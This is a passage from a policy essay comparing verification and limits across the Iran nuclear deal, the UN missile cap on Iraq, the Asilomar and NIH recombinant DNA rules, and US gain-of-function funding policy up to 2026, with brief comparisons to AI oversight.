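American monitors had judged Soviet nuclear tests from thousands of kilometers away, but in Iran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had people and instruments inside the plants. Instruments could measure the enrichment level as the gas flowed, and electronic seals reported whether anyone had opened them. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily and could also visit Fordow, an underground plant where Iran had agreed to stop enriching uranium for 15 years. When a centrifuge failed, the agency confirmed the failure before Iran replaced the machine with one from storage.

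American intelligence agencies thought that Iran, if it wanted a bomb, would more likely use a secret plant than a declared one. The deal therefore gave inspectors access further up the supply chain. For 20 years, they could count and number centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. For 25 years, they could track all the uranium ore concentrate that Iran produced or bought. To supply a secret plant, Iran would also have had to hide a source of uranium and the production of centrifuges.

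The agency could ask for access to an undeclared site if it suspected activity there and Iran's explanations did not satisfy it. The two sides then had 14 days to agree. After that, the deal's eight-member commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it, for a total of 24 days. Five votes were enough for a decision, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

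While the deal was in force, the agency reported that Iran was within its enrichment limits. It also reported that Iran's stock of heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, slightly exceeded a 130-ton level twice in 2016. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, still estimated the breakout time at about a year.

The agency could also detect very small breaches. The 300-kilogram limit, which includes the other elements in the gas, equals 202.8 kilograms of uranium alone. On July 1, 2019, the agency reported that Iran had 205.0 kilograms, about 1 percent over. By comparison, seismologists in the 1980s could not reliably tell a legal nuclear test from one 50 percent over the limit. The Iranian case slightly overstates the inspectors' ability, because Iran had told them in advance what it was going to do.

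### Iran's steps over the limits

President Trump announced on May 8, 2018, that the United States was leaving the deal. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then exceeded them one at a time. A week after Iran exceeded the stockpile limit, the agency reported enrichment to 4.5 percent. Iranian officials said Iran would return to the limits if the other parties delivered the promised sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association thought that Iran's advance notice and the reversibility of its steps supported that claim.

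By February 2020 Iran's stockpile had reached about 1,510 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas, five times the limit. To make a bomb, Iran would have enriched natural uranium in four steps, to 3.5 percent, then 20, 60 and 90. A country that already has roughly 1,000 kilograms of low-enriched gas can skip the first step, which accounts for most of the work. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021.

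| Date | Iran's situation | Published estimate of breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | Gas at nearly 20 percent in stock | 1 to 1.6 months (Albright and Burkhard) |
| Before January 2016 | Over 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges installed, 14 tons of gas at about 3.5 percent | 2.2 months (Albright and Burkhard) |
| January 2016 | Limits in force | 12.4 months, or 7 to 8 with stored IR-2m machines (Albright and Burkhard) |
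| February 2020 | Stockpile five times the limit | 3.8 months (Albright and Burkhard) |
| June 2020 | Over 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones enriching | 3 to 6 months (Arms Control Association) |
| June 2022 | Gas at 60 percent in stock | Zero (Albright and Burkhard) |

The last estimate uses a different measure. In *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) reasoned that Iran already held enough uranium at 60 percent to make a nuclear explosive without enriching it further. Reaching 90 percent would have taken a few more weeks. Either way, almost none of the one-year margin remained.

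### The position in late 2026

By June 2025 Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. On June 12 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to the text of an agency report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. UN sanctions returned that September after Britain, France and Germany invoked the deal's procedure for restoring them. Iran and the agency had just agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November.

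A second war began on February 28, 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end it, and the agency's chief said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Fighting resumed about two weeks after the ceasefire. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reported that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council the same month.

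In its November 13 report, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. This finding reflects missing information and does not prove that Iran diverted anything. One gap concerns an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025, the day before the bombing started. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

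Nobody outside Iran can now calculate a breakout time with much confidence, because the size of the stockpile and the number of working centrifuges are unknown. Iran Watch notes that nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges were installed but idle before the 2025 strikes, and that some may have survived. The agency had not monitored centrifuge production since early 2021. Particle.news' *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran’s Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged*, an aggregator's summary, gives an American estimate of nine to twelve months. That estimate includes the time needed to build a usable device, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table.

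### Expiry dates and know-how

Critics of the deal objected most to its expiry dates. The ten-year limit on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026 even if every party had kept to the deal. From the end of year eight, Iran could also make up to 200 a year of each of two advanced models, at first without rotors. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American policy institute, warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the ten-year limit ended. The Wisconsin Project agreed that breakout time would shrink after ten years.

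Defenders replied that the other limits lasted longer. The Arms Control Association pointed to restrictions in years 11 to 13 that were meant to hold Iran's total enrichment capacity steady. The limits on stockpile and enrichment level would have run to 2031, and monitoring of centrifuge parts would have continued after that. This answers the objection for the first 13 years. After that, a growing number of better centrifuges would have cut the breakout time even with a small stockpile, since doubling the capacity roughly halves the time.

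The other complaint was that Iran kept its plants, its engineers and its research on better centrifuges. The Arms Control Association conceded that limits cannot erase knowledge, and argued that governments should also address Iran's reasons for wanting a bomb. Bombing does not erase it either. Antony Blinken, a former US secretary of state who defends the deal, argued in November 2026 that strikes had damaged Iran's program without ending the threat, according to IBTimes UK's *Antony Blinken Warns Iran Could Rebuild Its Nuclear Programme Despite US Strikes*.

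Events after 2018 support the deal's defenders on the question of expiring limits. Iran's breakout time reached zero in mid-2022, three and a half years before the first major limit would have lapsed. The U.S. withdrawal brought forward the outcome that critics feared, and Washington had no replacement with longer limits. The critics were closer to right about know-how. Iran's breakout time fell to zero only about three years after its first breach, which would not have been possible without the machines and skills it had kept.

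### A range limit for a defeated state

The UN Security Council imposed a much simpler cap on Iraq in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up every ballistic missile with a range of more than 150 kilometers, and the means of making them. During the war Iraq had fired dozens of modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The cap used distance as its safety margin, since a 150-kilometer missile fired from Iraqi soil could not reach Israel, though it could still reach Kuwait City.

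A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so even range, which seems easier to measure than breakout time, has no single value. The resolution did not specify a warhead weight, so UN inspectors asked what range a design was capable of, and they added proxies that were easier to check. In 1994 they told Iraq to keep its missiles less than 600 millimeters wide, and in 1997 they barred it from using the engines of certain anti-aircraft missiles in ballistic missiles.

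The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. When they returned in November 2002, Iraq had a new missile, the Al-Samoud 2, which was 760 millimeters wide and used an anti-aircraft missile's engine. Iraq's own declaration showed that one had flown 183 kilometers in a test, 22 percent over the 150-kilometer limit. Iraqi officials argued that missiles had overshot because they flew without their full weight of equipment. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, referred the question to an international panel of missile experts. In February 2003 the panel concluded unanimously, from Iraq's data, that both versions of the missile could exceed the limit.

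Blix ordered Iraq to begin destroying the missiles by March 1. Iraq met the deadline and had destroyed about 70 when the inspectors left on March 18. Blix called this a substantial measure of disarmament, but President George W. Bush had already described the missiles as the tip of the iceberg. The invasion began two days after the inspectors left. Investigators later found Iraqi designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometers, so the cap had limited Iraq's missile production more than its ambitions.

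Iraq had no say in its limit, so the Security Council could set a low figure with no expiry date. Resolution 687 offered to end the ban on imports from Iraq, including oil, once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed the required disarmament. The Council still needed inspectors and the threat of force to maintain the limit, and Iraq exceeded it while the inspectors were away. The Iran deal's text, as NTI reproduces it, calls Iran's measures "voluntary". To win Iran's consent, the other governments had to accept expiry dates and let it keep thousands of centrifuges. In return they got far better access than they could have had without its cooperation. Iran's consent also depended on sanctions relief, so when the United States withdrew that relief, Iran could present each breach as a response.

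Neither state avoided an attack. The invasion of Iraq began while the country was destroying its illegal missiles, because American aims went well beyond missile range. In November 2026, when talks over Iran's enriched uranium had stalled, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, drew on his country's experience to ask what an agreement was worth if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed (Republic World, *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*).

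## Limits by type of experiment: recombinant DNA from 1974

Biologists in the early 1970s could not measure the danger of a gene experiment the way naval negotiators could weigh a ship or seismologists could estimate a bomb's yield, so they limited kinds of experiment instead. The limits began in 1974 as a pause that scientists asked of one another. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued detailed rules.

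NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) described the technique for the public. A researcher cuts DNA from two organisms with an enzyme that leaves matching ends, then mixes the pieces so that they join. One piece is a vector, which can carry the other into a living cell and is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. The researcher puts the joined molecule into a host, usually the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, whose descendants carry the foreign gene. The host caused the most worry because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A laboratory strain carrying a gene for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or from a tumor virus might escape and spread that gene.

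### The pause of 1974

The controversy started with one planned experiment. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, worked on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz planned to copy its genes in *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course, and one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. After consulting other scientists, Berg postponed the *E. coli* step indefinitely, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who was NIH's director during most of the dispute.

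Berg's restraint did not bind other scientists. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) joined two plasmids and copied them in *E. coli*. Later that year, with another of Berg's students, they did the same with frog DNA. Other scientists asked for the plasmids, and some of them planned the kind of tumor-virus experiment Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

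Scientists at a conference in June 1973 had already voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee. The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* in July 1974. Its eleven signers included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or toxin-making ability they lacked, or combine resistances in ways not found in nature. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

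The signers asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might mean losing some worthwhile research. It was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them.

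Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light. There is still good reason to believe it, because the pause lasted only seven months and left much of the field open. A secret experiment would also have been of little use to academic scientists, who earn credit by publishing. Some scientists gave up work already under way. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop his ongoing experiments of the first type.

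### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Three working groups were to propose rules for plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. The plasmid group proposed the most elaborate scheme. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. Watson called for an end to the pause he had helped start. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organizers, asked him what had changed in six months.

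Specialists in each field worried that outsiders would restrict their work, and some judged their own field more harshly than others did. The virus group at first thought most experiments could go ahead under existing cancer-research rules. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented, wanting researchers to wait for safer vectors. The next day the whole group endorsed biological safeguards as well as physical ones. Stanley Falkow, who had served in the plasmid group, later complained that scientists who worked with microorganisms faced the strictest prohibitions.

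On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts and federal agencies might become involved if someone were harmed. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organizers drafted a statement overnight, and on the last morning Berg called for a show of hands. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording.

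The conference ended the pause for most experiments, provided researchers took suitable precautions. At its first meeting the next day, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Matching precautions to experiments

The final statement, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), tied the strictness of laboratory precautions to the estimated risk. It set out four graded sets of precautions, called containment levels.

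| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
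| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure kept lower than outside, weakened hosts and vectors |
| High | Experiments that could create an organism able to cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

These precautions included two kinds of barrier. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, for example with filters and air locks. Biological containment uses hosts and vectors that can barely survive or spread outside it. The biologist Sydney Brenner championed biological containment at the conference, and the final statement treated it as the more important barrier. Researchers who used a safer host could work in a less elaborate laboratory.

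The organizers also listed experiments that nobody should yet do at any level. These involved DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, and cultures of more than 10 liters if the altered organisms could make a harmful product. The 10-liter limit was the closest the scheme came to a numerical cap. Larger operations seemed riskier, but the organizers gave no reason for choosing 10 liters.

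Suppose a researcher in 1975 wanted to copy the rat gene for insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. She starts by putting unsorted fragments of rat DNA into *E. coli*. Because rats are warm-blooded, their DNA might contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so she needs a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host and vector. She could work in a low-risk laboratory if she used frog DNA instead.

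Once she has isolated the gene and knows exactly what it contains, she can continue in the moderate-risk laboratory with ordinary vectors, or move to a low-risk laboratory when safer vectors become available. If she then wants to grow 20 liters of the bacteria to produce insulin, she may have to stop. The organizers counted as toxic any substance that could disturb an animal's metabolism if bacteria living in the animal made it. Insulin, though a medicine, arguably qualifies. A project could therefore change categories as the researcher learned more and increased the scale.

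### The NIH guidelines of 1976

NIH's advisory committee spent a year and a half on permanent rules, and Fredrickson issued them on June 23, 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The committee still matched precautions to experiments, defining four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3. The rat insulin experiment needed P3 and EK2.

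The guidelines banned experiments with DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, with genes for potent toxins, or likely to make plant diseases more severe. They also banned the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment and transfers of drug resistance that could make a useful drug less effective. The 10-liter limit stayed for cultures known to make harmful products, though NIH could grant exceptions.

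A researcher's institution had to set up a biohazards committee, which certified that the laboratory, its procedures and its staff's training met the required level. The scientists who reviewed grant applications for NIH also judged whether the applicant had chosen the right level. The national advisory committee handled changes to the rules and the approval of new hosts and vectors. NIH did not routinely inspect laboratories, so compliance depended largely on what researchers and their institutions reported.

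Two months later, NIH conceded in a draft environmental statement that confidence in the rules "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists". An environmental review would normally have come before the rules, but Fredrickson decided not to wait because he thought dangerous organisms were more likely to escape while there were no rules.

### Who had to follow the rules

The guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors from the day of their release (NIH, 1976). A committee of federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from everyone who did recombinant DNA research with federal money. The guidelines were not law. An agency could enforce them on researchers who received federal funds, but the guidelines did not cover privately funded work (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

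This left companies free to ignore the guidelines, as critics had pointed out before NIH issued them. The gap mattered less in universities. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served on NIH's advisory committee, notes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that most of the money for recombinant DNA research was federal, so scientists knew they could lose their grants for a breach. American policy on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous later relied on the same threat.

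Companies could choose methods that the rules restricted less. Boyer cofounded Genentech in April 1976 and wanted to produce human insulin in bacteria. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, the highest containment level. In early 1977 he instead arranged for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which fell outside the restrictions on animal DNA (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Genentech used it to make insulin in bacteria in September 1978.

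Unlike most of the tricks that warship designers used, building the gene chemically removed much of the danger behind the rule. NIH's main worry about animal DNA was that it might carry unknown viral genes, and a gene assembled by chemists had none. The smaller worry, about gut bacteria that made insulin, remained.

In 1980 and 1981, Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly nevertheless chose to submit their plans for large-scale production to NIH's advisory committee. The committee had to decide whether to discuss the companies' trade secrets in closed meetings. Fredrickson encouraged it to review such plans until the Food and Drug Administration could build up its own expertise.

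Local governments could regulate researchers whom NIH could not. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked for a three-month halt to experiments at the P3 and P4 levels. It later extended the halt while a panel of residents studied the risks. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that allowed P3 work with extra safeguards and banned P4 work. It also applied the NIH guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the city, regardless of who funded it. The city had largely accepted the scientists' rules, but its review delayed local research by about half a year.

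### Two breaches

In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF, started cloning the rat insulin gene with a new plasmid called pBR322. He thought NIH had cleared it for use, but NIH had approved the plasmid without yet certifying it, a separate step that the rules required. Yi reports that the laboratory learned of the mistake on February 4 but kept working with the clones and showed that one contained the insulin gene. The laboratory eventually destroyed the clones.

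The breach became known after rumors led the university to investigate. The laboratory's official report to NIH is dated January 20, 1978, about a year after the work began. Meanwhile, the team had published a successful experiment with another plasmid, completed only three weeks after NIH certified that plasmid. The short interval raised suspicions that the experiment had not happened as the paper described. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

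The breach posed little danger, since the plasmid was as safe before NIH certified it as it was afterward. But it exposed a weakness in the checks. The local committee had not caught the mistake in time, and researchers competing to be first had strong reasons to keep working after they found it.

The second breach brought a heavier penalty. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, for the blood disorder thalassemia by altering their cells with recombinant DNA. He did not have authorization. A committee of NIH employees found that he had broken both the guidelines and the federal rules that protect human subjects. Fredrickson imposed the penalties the committee recommended, which affected Cline's existing grants and his ability to win new ones for three years. NIH could penalize Cline for work done abroad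 because it funded his research in the United States.

### Relaxing the rules

The Asilomar organizers intended the first rules to be temporary. They expected researchers to start with strict precautions and adjust them as knowledge improved, and proposed annual meetings to reassess the risks. NIH also promised to review its guidelines continuously. Even so, Fredrickson writes that nobody substantively relaxed the Asilomar agreements until the end of 1978.

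Evidence for relaxing the rules was available earlier. At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague had presented evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, posed little risk of passing plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977, scientists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. Biologists then discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt many genes in higher organisms. Bacteria cannot remove introns, so they usually cannot make a working protein from a natural animal gene. Yi cites this discovery as one reason NIH first relaxed the rules on DNA from higher organisms.

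The work on K-12 addressed whether the host could cause disease or spread its genes. Introns made animal genes less likely to work in bacteria, but bacterial toxin genes have no introns, so this did not ease concerns about them. The evidence therefore supported lower containment levels for many experiments, but not lifting every ban.

Walters blames much of the delay on the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines. Without one, people could mistake a proposal to change a rule for an attempt to break it. He also thinks pressure from the secretary of health, education and welfare and the threat of a new regulatory agency made NIH more cautious. By early 1979 Singer, an early advocate of caution, was complaining that NIH's advisory committee had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulator.

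The NIH director decided on changes to the rules, with the committee's advice. In late 1978 Fredrickson expanded the committee to include more people from outside science, and it then approved major relaxations. In 1980 and 1981 some of the scientists who had organized Asilomar wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, relaxed the rules further but kept the committee. By about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

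The rules themselves also made revision harder. Scientists could not show that an experiment was safe without doing something like it, and they could not do the most worrying experiments. Fredrickson describes this problem at Asilomar, and in his memoir he says that the rules made it harder to determine the real risks. Researchers partly got around the problem by studying the host bacterium without adding dangerous genes. Similarly, an AI developer cannot fully test a larger model's abilities before training it.

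Walters estimates that Asilomar and NIH's committee set recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most. He served on the committee, so this is a participant's judgment, but the race to make insulin gives it some support. Genentech made human insulin in bacteria about 19 months after it chose the artificial gene. The limits also burdened some researchers more than others. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who was competing with Genentech, had to take his experiments to a P4 laboratory in Britain.

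The guidelines still govern NIH-funded research, and local biosafety committees do most of the reviewing. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for an AI safety institute, found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. The national committee took on the review of human gene therapy proposals in the 1980s. NIH ended that role in 2019 and gave the committee the broader job of advising on new biotechnologies.

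### Self-restraint or self-interest?

Admirers of Asilomar stress that scientists interrupted their own research before anyone had been harmed. Walters thinks this was prudent given what scientists knew in 1975 and strengthened public trust. Because of this restraint, Berg's group gave up its most promising line of work, while Cohen and Boyer gained credit for gene cloning by working with plasmids and frog DNA.

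The good safety record is weaker evidence that the rules worked. None of the feared accidents happened, but the guidelines may have had little to do with that, because the experiments turned out to pose no unusual danger. Fredrickson argues that people should judge the conference by what its participants could have known. That is a fair way to judge the decision to pause, but it does not show that the precautions would have worked against a real hazard.

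Critics have long objected to the conference's narrow agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but did not invite him. In an open letter, Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, asked the conference to continue the pause until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

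The narrow agenda was practical, since 150 specialists could hardly have settled the ethics of altering human beings in three and a half days. But it also meant that the people with the most to gain from the research, in some cases financially, decided which risks to consider.

In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Both had signed the letter asking others to stop. In an account published fifty years after the conference, Yi reports that news of the application circulated at Asilomar, although most researchers in the field did not yet know about it. Robert Helling, who had worked with both men, asked Cohen about it there, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

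Stanford argued that it could use the patent to enforce safety, and Cohen later said that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. In principle, this could have extended the guidelines to private companies, which were not bound by them. Yi finds little evidence that patent control worked, and even the Stanford official who managed the patent told NIH that scientists' own restraint was the main safeguard. The patent application shows that the pause did nothing to slow the race for ownership. It does not show that the safety concerns were insincere, since Berg had dropped his own experiment three years before the application and disliked the idea of a patent.

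Asilomar also helped scientists keep control of the rules. Baltimore told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that the plasmid group's proposals would turn into legislation, and voted against the final statement. Cohen later worked to defeat legislation on recombinant DNA research.

NIH's guidelines were stricter than the ones scientists had chosen for themselves, so fear of a law did not make the rules lax. That fear did slow changes to the rules, because any relaxation risked giving Congress a reason to act. Congress debated several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, and NIH stayed in charge of the rules after adding more outsiders to its committee.

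## Limits by withholding money: gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

The threat of losing grants kept most American academic biologists within NIH's recombinant DNA rules. From 2014, the US government used the same threat to limit experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Because this did not require a new law, the government could act quickly, but later administrations could also easily lift the limit, rewrite it and bring it back.

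### The bird-flu experiments and the pause of 2012

In late 2011, two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made forms of the bird-flu virus H5N1 that could pass between mammals. They wanted to know whether the virus could acquire this ability. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed roughly half of those with confirmed infections. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, or that someone might use the published results to make it.

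NIH had funded both teams, and its leaders defended the work before the papers came out. Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious-disease institute, argued that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. In *The Fauci factor* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand, and that such work cannot predict the next pandemic, which turned out to come from a coronavirus. His first point is stronger than his second, because knowledge about H5N1 could still be useful if that virus ever caused a pandemic.

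In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and dozens of other flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of work. They planned to stop for 60 days but did not resume until January 2013, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Like the recombinant DNA pause of 1974, the pause relied on scientists' restraint. But this time the most disputed experiments were already finished, so the pause mainly gave governments time to write rules.

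The US government issued its first new rules during the pause. In March 2012 it told federal agencies to review all the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, according to Akst's *Risky Research Review*. The aim was to find "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate work whose results could also help someone make a weapon.

### The funding pause of 2014

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer, the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. The pause covered only experiments that could reasonably be expected to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them, through the respiratory tract. Studies of natural strains could continue unless they were likely to have that effect. The White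 House also asked scientists who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily.

According to press reports from when the pause ended, it initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Some coronavirus researchers had complained that the pause blocked work they needed for testing vaccines. MERS does not readily infect ordinary mice, so they had been adapting the virus to infect them. This could count as making the virus more harmful to a mammal.

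The government could withhold money for foreign research as easily as for American research, but only if officials decided that the pause covered a project. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Britschgi (2025) says that NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China during the pause. NIH officials have denied that this work met the government's definition.

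### A review panel with little to review

The White House had meant the 2014 pause to last only until it had a policy for such experiments. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for reviewing them, and NIH lifted the pause. An HHS panel would now weigh the risks and benefits of each of the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund it.

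The panel saw only the projects that the funding agency sent to it, which did not include the Wuhan experiments. According to Britschgi, it reviewed only a handful of projects and let almost all of them proceed unchanged.

Few scientists do such experiments, so a low number of reviews does not by itself show that the framework failed. But the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether outsiders should examine it, and outsiders could not easily check that decision. In 2022, critics called for more openness about these decisions, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. A rule that let each AI company decide which of its models needed outside review would have the same weakness.

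The framework also had gaps. Boston University said in 2022 that one of its coronavirus studies fell outside the rules because it had no federal funding. That year, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on such research, drafted a proposal to review work on pathogens even if they killed only a small share of those infected, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times. Covid had shown that a virus with a low fatality rate could do enormous harm by infecting many people.

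The board's final recommendations in 2023 drew complaints from the other side. The Dispatch, an American news and opinion site, reports that many researchers feared the proposals might restrict studies of minor pathogens, including those that cause the common cold.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued its *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which combined the rules for dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens. More studies would need special review than before, but fewer than under the 2023 proposals, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a Science article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Funding agencies would still decide which experiments needed the strictest review.

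The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to replace it. The order paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, and ended funding for such research in "countries of concern", such as China and Iran. The White House said the order would discourage the "subjective interpretation" that researchers had used to avoid oversight, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*. The order also called for a strategy to limit and track privately funded work.

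Officials had 120 days, until September 2, 2025, to produce the new policy. They missed the deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. He said officials had disagreed about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

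NIH had to apply the order's broad definition to its existing grants. In July 2025 it suspended funding for 40 projects. Many involved bacteria or fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers molecular biologist who has long opposed gain-of-function research, accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report dangerous projects. He said dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird-flu viruses should have been on the list.

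Ebright's explanation is plausible but unproven. NIH staff may also have read the definition differently from him. Either way, the list suggests that who applied the definition mattered more than the change to it. Projects that even strong critics considered harmless lost their funding, while the projects that most worried those critics continued.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The White House approved the replacement policy on July 20, 2026, and published it eight days later. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition has two conditions, and an experiment must meet both.

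The first condition concerns what the experiment does to a biological agent, a term that covers microbes, toxins and other infectious material that can cause harm. The experiment must seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of doing so:

1. The agent becomes more harmful. This includes the creation of "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.
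2. It can overcome helpful immune responses or make a vaccine against it less effective.
3. It resists useful drugs or other treatments, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, spreads more easily or is easier to disperse.
5. It can infect different species or different tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

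The second condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include trade losses in farming and a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system. The harm can also come from information the research produces.

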